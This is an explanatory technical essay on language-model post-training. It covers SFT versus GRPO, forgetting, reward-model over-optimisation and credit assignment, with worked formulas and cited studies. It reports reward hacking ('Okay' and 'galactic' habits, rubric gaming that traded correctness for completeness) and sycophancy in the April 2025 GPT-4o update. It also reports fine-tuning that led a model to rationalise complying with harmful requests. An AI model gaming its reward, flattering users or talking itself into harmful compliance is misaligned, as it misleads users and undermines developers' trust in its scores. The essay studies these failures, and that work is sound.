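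Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on instruction following and similar tests were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because they didn't match total computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. SFT also used a stronger model's reasoning, whereas GRPO was limited to what the starting model could produce.

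Training on examples with long reasoning also made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. It justified complying, despite its own objections, with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of its responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% before training. All the examples were about maths, so screening them for harmful content wouldn't have prevented this.

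### What reinforcement learning adds to good examples

Developers usually run SFT first, so the practical question is often how much reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using artificial problems about faulty AI training runs. The model is given a configuration and some logs, and has to identify the fault and correct the settings. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 perfect answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO.

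In a study that cost $8.69 in computing, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the average score by 51.5 points out of 100 on a held-out set with different wording and variants of the faults. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then added 0.33 points on the task types chosen in advance for the test (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). GRPO alone added only 3.0 points to the starting model's score.

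The model's remaining mistakes may help explain why GRPO had so little effect. GRPO learns from differences in score between rollouts for the same prompt, so when every rollout gets the same score, there's nothing to reinforce. On 89 of the 163 held-out problems that SFT hadn't fully solved, three samples from the model got identical scores. The model was usually making the same mistake each time, and sampling again rarely produced a better answer. Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis because they measured the agreement after training rather than during it.

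GRPO therefore concentrates on problems the model solves some of the time. SFT can imitate this by leaving out unsuitable examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. Hou and colleagues likewise used about 10,000 problems that the model had solved during reinforcement learning, and got better results outside mathematics than with a larger set that included problems it never solved.

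The small gain after SFT shouldn't be taken as typical. It comes from a single training run of only 60 steps on a small model. The program that generated the problems also generated flawless answers to them, which no existing program can do for a task like explaining mortgages, so the task was about as favourable to SFT as a task can be.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Soft-SVeRL*, on a task closer to RLHF. They trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements. One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, another judged whether a response met each item, and the reward was the fraction of items the response met. For example, if a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that gives three bullet points about Paris but uses the word scores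 two-thirds.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on responses from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The judge for reinforcement learning was GPT-OSS-20B, which is only a sixth of the size:

| Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the larger model's responses | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
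| Reinforcement learning with the smaller judge | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

The 2.3-point lead on instruction following isn't very certain, because the test had only 541 prompts. The difference in maths is more interesting, because neither method's training data included maths. The model lost some of the ability it already had after SFT, but not after reinforcement learning. The comparison is worth repeating with SFT examples drawn from the RL-trained model, or with several responses per prompt, since both helped in the experiments of Hou and colleagues.

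The quality of the judge mattered. When Dash and colleagues used the unchanged starting model as the judge, instruction following stayed at 73.8%. It rose to 77.0% when the model judged its own responses and they also trained it as a judge and penalised it for approving responses too easily.

### Forgetting

RL may appear to generalise better than SFT partly because it causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, SFT had damaged the model's other abilities much more than RL had.

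The damage could be predicted from how far training had moved the model, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. This distance explained 96% of the variation in damage in a toy experiment and 71% in language models.

The toy experiment shows why training on examples can change a model more than the task requires. A small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if the pictured digit is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Reinforcement learning rewards any of them, while an SFT example gives only one.

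Suppose the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the other 0.5. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the same four-to-one ratio, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its KL divergence from the starting network is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the answer in every example happens to be "8", SFT pushes the network toward a policy that is equally accurate but much further from the starting network, with a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

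Shenfeld and colleagues then used SFT to train a model on the labels that would change it least, and it forgot less than a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL). When they fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, it forgot about as much as the RL-trained model had. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. This also helps explain why Hou and colleagues got better results with examples from the RL-trained model than with examples from a stronger but unrelated one.

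Reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting model in these experiments even without a KL penalty. Making bad responses less likely wasn't necessary either, since an on-policy method that only reinforced correct ones also caused little forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the benefit mainly to on-policy data, but suggests that the data can be slightly out of date, since sampling new responses at the start of each pass may be enough. According to Lambert, the SFT loss trains the policy to give probability to everything in the examples, even text very unlike its own, whereas on-policy training adjusts responses that the policy already produces.

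### Differences inside the networks

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference inside the models. They trained two Qwen models on the same maths data with each method. They then compared features across the models using a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models in terms of one shared set of features.

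SFT created many features that the starting model had hardly used, most of them early in training, and discarded some old ones. Reinforcement learning kept most of the original features and gradually changed their importance. This fits the results on forgetting, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT. Reinforcement learning did better there only because it preserved more of what the model could already do. In the smaller model, however, it raised the score on the same test from 20.1% to 50.5%.

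Shi, Han and colleagues also identified 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that were more active on questions the RL-trained model answered correctly and the starting model didn't. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Turning them up in the starting models corrected 12% to 56% of their wrong answers on them.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting models had got all of these questions wrong. If a question has four options, as most of these do, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. For the smaller model, the gains were between 21% and 38%. The features had similar effects on two tests that hadn't been used to find them, but the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show whether these particular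 ones matter. The SFT models also copied another model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether examples closer to the model's own writing would have changed the model as much.

### Who could supply the examples?

SFT is most likely to match reinforcement learning when the model is capable enough to learn from the examples, training goes on long enough, and the examples show several good ways of doing each task without differing too much from what the model would write itself. Whether a developer can get such examples depends on the task.

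If a program can generate problems along with their solutions, it makes sense to train on those first and check what reinforcement learning adds before paying for much of it. People can write examples for almost anything, but not on this scale. At 20 minutes each, 138,000 responses would take 46,000 hours, and a contractor who has explained mortgages once may struggle to write seven more usefully different explanations.

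A stronger model can write examples cheaply, and many developers now rely on this. However, the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy from. The teacher's skill may also have come from reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Qwen3-32B as the teacher with DeepSeek R1, a model known for being trained that way. In such cases, SFT can save a great deal of money by passing on what reinforcement learning found, but someone still had to do the reinforcement learning first.

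The remaining source of examples is the model itself. Its responses are the closest to what it already writes, so they should cause the least forgetting, and it can produce as many as the developer can afford. (In on-policy distillation, a stronger model grades these responses token by token.) But fine-tuning a model on all of its responses would teach it very little, so something has to pick out the good ones. A program can do this for a maths problem, but for an explanation of a mortgage it will usually be a reward model or an AI judge. How well that model chooses then limits the quality of the examples.

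## Where does a learned reward stop being reliable?

A reward model that ranks three out of four pairs of responses correctly can still be a poor training target. Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning keeps shifting the language model's responses towards whatever scores higher. A response can score higher because it is better or because the reward model overrates it. Past some point, more training raises the score while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the language model exploits a particular flaw in the reward model.

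### Picking the winner also picks the error

Suppose a reward model scores three explanations of a mortgage, and each score is the true quality plus an error:

| Explanation | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example of monthly payments | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bike analogy | 1.5 | +0.6 | 2.1 |
| History of banking | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The learned reward's errors average zero, but the bike analogy ranks first only because its score is 0.6 too high. A perfect judge would have picked the worked example.

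With more candidates, the winner's error tends to be larger. Say quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an expected score of 2.5, and half of that is error. With 1,000 responses the expected score is 4.6, and half is still error. If quality and error both average zero, the general rule is

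$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Errors like these waste some effort but never make the responses worse, because expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy changes. Suppose the labellers compared explanations with zero, one or two worked examples and usually preferred more. The rule "more examples are better" fits those comparisons. A policy trained on that rule might end up writing explanations with ten examples, which no labeller has ever compared.

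### How far a policy can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold model to score the results throughout.

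The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted one formula for picking the best of $n$ samples and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL penalty's $\beta$, sets how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at a distance of 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is back to zero at a distance of 5. Choosing the best of $n$ responses produces a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted runs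 of up to 60,000 well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. If $\alpha$ stays the same, halving $\beta$ in the example doubles the best achievable gain. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

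Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

### What newer work has changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in average true quality can't exceed

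$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When the comparisons are the limit, going from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further adds risk without raising the ceiling.

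Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so comparisons give no information about responses outside them. This assumption rules out the main reason to expect a learned reward to work on new wordings. But the experiments used new prompts, so the reward models must have generalised, and the curve still fitted. The results therefore support the formula more than its explanation. The researchers also only selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or an actual training run.

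In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a recent 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They used one reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences about counselling replies and another based on readers' preferences about short stories. The scores from both reward models kept rising, but on separate benchmarks counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and writing quality fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

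The tricks were easy to see. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. AI judges scored the benchmarks and may have made mistakes, but a second judge found a similar drop in counselling quality, and it would be hard to argue that the problem with the stories was only a matter of taste.

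### Paying for distance

The KL penalty counters this drift by penalizing any move away from the reference model, including useful ones. Suppose the reference model starts 1% of its replies with "Okay". A policy that always starts that way is 100 times as likely to do so, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 brings a penalty of about 0.46 points. If the reference model corrects a common misunderstanding about mortgages 1% of the time, a policy that always corrects it gets the same penalty.

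Restricting divergence also restricts how much quality can improve. Under the bound from Aouad and colleagues, a permitted divergence of 2 lets average quality rise by at most two standard deviations, however good the reward model is. Raising that maximum to four standard deviations requires a permitted divergence of 8.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the small reward model's score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Developers also use the penalty to keep training steady.

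### Comparisons go out of date

A developer can collect new comparisons instead of keeping the policy near the old ones. Touvron and colleagues gathered over 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, they used responses from the latest Llama 2 model, because the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on unfamiliar kinds of responses.

Responses also become harder for a reward model to rank as the policy improves, because a policy that has stopped writing terrible responses produces more pairs that are close in quality. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, but only 54.7% when they thought the difference was negligible or were unsure.

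Other teams also report that reward models go stale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that a developer repeatedly improved in production. Its reward models were roughly 55–60% accurate on later batches of ordinary comparisons and 50–55% accurate on later batches from interactive chats. Retraining on each new batch raised accuracy on that batch. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports 56% accuracy for a reward model trained on other models' responses and then used to judge the target model's.

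Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four rounds. They did not test this calculation. New rounds undo only the errors that come from drift and don't reduce ordinary noise in the scores.

### Rufus-Air's failed prompt sets

Amazon's Rufus-Air improved with an off-the-shelf reward model and no new comparisons, but it took several attempts to find prompts for which this worked. Chang and colleagues first used all the prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They then removed every prompt whose example responses were missing or degenerate, about a third of the total.

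The next attempt used HelpSteer3, whose prompts are more varied and complex. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Training on prompts about following detailed instructions or using tools failed too, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met a complicated set of constraints.

HelpSteer3 had looked promising because, of the three public datasets the team considered, it had the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. So a reward model can separate existing responses clearly and still be unreliable for judging new ones. The team went back to the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, whose example responses average under 80 tokens. Rufus-Air is therefore evidence that a borrowed reward model can work on fairly simple conversation, but it also gives reason to be cautious about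 using one for much else.

### Learning to please

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still lead to harmful behavior if people reward the wrong thing. The best-known case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth.

A mild bias among labellers is enough. If a share $p$ of them prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the best policy under RLHF multiplies that response's odds by

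$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two responses are equally good except that one agrees with a user's mistaken belief about mortgages, and labellers choose that one 55% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ would multiply the odds of that response by about 55. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 98% of the time afterwards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in the comparisons enters the reward and how optimisation then amplifies it. There is some evidence of such a bias in the HH-RLHF dataset, where people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary of earlier research in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The gold-model experiments can't detect this problem because they define the gold model's preferences as correct.

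On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

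OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offline tests didn't detect the problem and some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials liked it. Such trials are a poor test for flattery because they measure much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

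### When no single score fits

Labellers can also disagree because users legitimately want different things. Suppose 60% of users want a short explanation of a mortgage and 40% want a thorough one. A reward model that can't tell the two groups apart gives short explanations a slightly higher reward. With a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, training on that reward raises the odds of a short explanation more than 3,000-fold, so the policy gives almost everyone the short version. Asking users what they want, or including their preference in the prompt, would help more than estimating the average preference more accurately.

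Scores can't represent every set of preferences. Suppose three labellers rank explanations A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three explanations the same score, even though each labeller has a clear favourite.

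Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. Separate models are only a partial solution because the developer still has to decide how to combine the two scores, and comparisons of responses can't determine that choice.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

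A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, often reasons about them in writing, and then picks the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained one on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model. The generative model was much better at ranking pairs but hardly better as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues blame the way a judge's verdict is converted into a number. The usual method uses the probability the judge gives to its verdict, but after a page of reasoning that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better the response is. They instead compared the policy's responses with one another and rewarded each for the number of comparisons it won. Ranking-based rewards of this kind raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

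The extra judgements take a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 16 responses requires 120 judgements, so the team also tested a version that compares each response with only a few fixed ones. Ranking gets more information from the judge, but a judge biased toward flattery will still award flattering responses more wins.

### Checklists and how models game them

Some AI judges apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria, to each prompt. Developers can read the rubric to see what it rewards, but policies still exploit it.

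Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models checked the training judge's marks. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it didn't grow, staying between 15% and 28%.

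Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. If a criterion required a response to explain interest and give an example, they might accept a response that did only one. They also gave credit for points a response only implied, and for text that was on topic but never made the required point.

Using a strong judge didn't fix the rubrics. After training on medical questions with that judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's response for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about 1 point, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by almost 3.

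Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the panel reversed its verdict without the rubrics because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% for avoiding something or being verifiably correct. It is easy to list what an explanation of a mortgage should mention, but much harder to list every way it could mislead. The evidence for this cause is only a correlation, and no people took part in the final comparison. Still, the reversal is a serious problem for anyone using the rubrics as a reward.

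They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled its responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. When this difference stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too, so a developer could use the difference to decide when to end training.

Other teams change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates gaming before training starts and fixes the criteria that prove vulnerable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, make criteria stricter once the policy always meets them and easier if it never does. They also train the policy on responses written with the rubric in view. For an eight-billion-parameter model, fixed rubrics raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 50.5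 to 64.0, and the full method raised it to 66.4. Some of those benchmarks also use rubrics to score responses, so they could share the blind spot that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues kept the preference reward model and tried to catch its mistakes as they appeared. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every response and deducted half a point for each active penalty that applied. The system dropped a penalty once no sampled response triggered it.

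| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the decline and also raised the peak, which early stopping can't do. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the counselling benchmark in this table, which could have favoured the method, but the gain was similar in size when Kimi-K3 was the judge.

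They also tried to teach the reward model about its mistakes by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of about 30,000. In each new comparison, a response with one of the bad habits lost to one without. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, quality still rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new.

This is a good reason to monitor the policy throughout training instead of trying to perfect the reward model first. But the method can only penalise a habit that has already appeared in the responses and the supervising model identifies as bad. "Okay" and "galactic" are easy to spot, but a confident tone that makes wrong answers more persuasive would be much harder, especially if it also makes the supervising model more likely to accept those answers.

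## How can one score at the end teach hundreds of token choices?

Even a perfect reward model would give a 300-token explanation of a mortgage only one score, and training has to turn that score into adjustments at 300 positions. If the explanation is clear but gets the interest rate wrong, a low score doesn't show which words caused it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

The standard solution is crude. It gives every token in the response the same credit and relies on averaging over many responses.

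### Hundreds of decisions or one

The token-level formulation of reinforcement learning treats each token as a separate decision. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the reward to zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward model's score for the finished response. Developers often apply the KL penalty to each token as well, but it only measures how far each choice departs from the reference model, not whether that choice made the response better.

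The alternative is to treat the whole response as one decision. The policy picks a response to a prompt and immediately receives a score. Researchers call this a contextual bandit. *RAPID* (2025) uses this formulation in its algorithm for training small models on tasks such as maths and code.

The token-level and whole-response views describe the same process and lead to the same basic update. But estimating how well a half-finished response is going seems useful in the token-level view and unnecessary in the whole-response view.

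### The policy gradient

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the policy's average reward on a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Training needs the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible response. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy writes itself:

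$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A developer can estimate an average by sampling. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this equals

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, follows it directly. The sum inside the brackets is the same one SFT uses. SFT raises the probability of every token in a demonstration with a weight of 1, while REINFORCE does so for every token in a rollout with a weight of $r$. Since $r$ multiplies the whole sum, the wrong interest rate gets the same credit as the clear sentences around it.

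Averaging over many rollouts separates the choices that affect the score from those that don't. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write "home" or "house" and, independently, equally likely to give the right interest rate or the wrong one. The score is +0.5 if the rate is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. Every rollout then pushes the policy toward the right rate, either by rewarding it or by penalising the wrong one. The same updates make "home" more likely about half the time and less likely the other half, so their effects on that word mostly cancel. After 100 rollouts, the total push toward the right rate is ten times the typical net push on "home". If the score depended equally on ten such facts, reaching the same ratio for each would take about ten times as many rollouts.

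Tokens with equal credit can also change by different amounts. The network gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the chosen token's raw score is the credit multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets 50 times the push of one with a probability of 0.99. Many tokens in a response, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain, so their scores hardly change.

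### Subtracting what was expected

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change a reward model's loss, but it would badly disrupt plain REINFORCE. With scores of 100.5 and 99.5, each update would strongly raise the probability of the sampled rollout, whether it was right or wrong. The effect of the added 100 would cancel out on average, but in the example above it would make the noise about 200 times larger.

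The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and use $r-b$ as the weight. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is zero, as shown in the section on written examples. A natural choice is the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. The difference is then the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected.

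PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, learns its baseline. A second network, called the value function or critic, predicts the final score from the prompt and the response so far. Its prediction changes as the response goes on, so different tokens can get different advantages.

The table follows a response of three sentences, treating each as one step. The critic first predicts a score of 0.6, and the final score is 0.2:

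| Sentence | Prediction before it | Prediction after it | Change | Final score minus prediction before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear opening | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wrong interest rate | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Closing sentence | 0.3 | (score: 0.2) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The "Change" column assigns most of the blame to the sentence with the error, but only because the critic detected the error there. If the critic had missed it until the end, the column would have assigned the blame to the closing sentence. The last column depends less on the critic because it uses the actual score, but it assigns blame to the opening for a mistake that came later.

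Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, mixes the two:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\lambda^{k-t}\,\delta_k\quad\text{with}\quad \delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)+r_t$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves this out. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the "Change" column, and setting it to 1 gives the last column. Values in between balance the critic's bias against the noise in the final score.

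With a common setting of 0.95, a change in the critic's prediction 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. If the critic can't judge a response of hundreds of tokens until it is complete, the early tokens get almost no signal.

The critic also adds to the compute and memory needed for training, because it is another large network. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls accurate value functions notoriously difficult to train at this scale. Because of this difficulty, many developers have dropped the critic.

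### Other responses as the baseline

GRPO's baseline is the average score of all the rollouts for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts solve a maths problem and the reward is 1 or 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in the two successful rollouts gets an advantage of +0.75, and every token in the six failures gets −0.25. If six had succeeded, the advantages would be +0.25 and −0.75, so the rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude.

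Leave-one-out methods compare each rollout's score with the average of the others. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success is compared with an average of 1/7, for an advantage of +0.86, and each failure with 2/7, for −0.29. These advantages are 8/7 times GRPO's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that the leave-one-out estimate is unbiased. Including a rollout's own score in the average shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

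Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.46 in this example, giving +1.62 and −0.54. This puts prompts with large and small differences in score on a common scale, which can be a mistake when the score is noisy.

Chang and colleagues removed the division when they trained Rufus-Air to answer questions by searching the web. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and it didn't always give the same answer the same score. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed and all the others score lower by a gap $\Delta$, dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of

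$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between scores. With 16 rollouts, the only correct answer gets an advantage of 3.75. So does an answer that scored 0.1 more than 15 equally bad ones, perhaps because of random variation in the judge's scoring. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.09. Groups with few successes were common in this stage because the team had picked questions that the model answered correctly in one to three of eight attempts.

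They tested the choice with two runs that differed in nothing else. On held-out questions, the run without the division scored between 55.8% and 64.8%, and the run with it scored between 49.7% and 58.7%. The run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation. The size of the difference is uncertain, because with only 200 questions each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and repeated tests of the same two runs aren't independent. The result applies most directly to rewards with partial credit. When a program marks answers only right or wrong, the scores of a right and a wrong answer always differ by 1, so the division has no small difference to inflate.

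### What one score can teach

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a preference comparison carries at most one bit. Labellers are inconsistent, and if they pick the better response 75% of the time, a choice carries only about 0.19 bits about which response is better. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but they overlap, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

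Measured in bits, each SFT demonstration gives the model far more to learn from than a single score does. If the policy's perplexity on a 200-token demonstration is 2, each token carries one bit on average, for a total of 200 bits.

But most of those bits may be useless. If an explanation has 30 places where either of two phrasings would do, 30 bits only record which ones the writer chose. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that SFT cannot tell these details from the ones that matter, so the model has to store both. In reinforcement learning, $k$ rollouts with a reward of 1 or 0 provide at most $k$ bits per prompt, but those bits are about whether the response was good.

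If that is right, reinforcement learning should need less room in the model to store what it learns. Morris and colleagues tested this by freezing a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and training as few as 13 added parameters, which together take up 26 bytes. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
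| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

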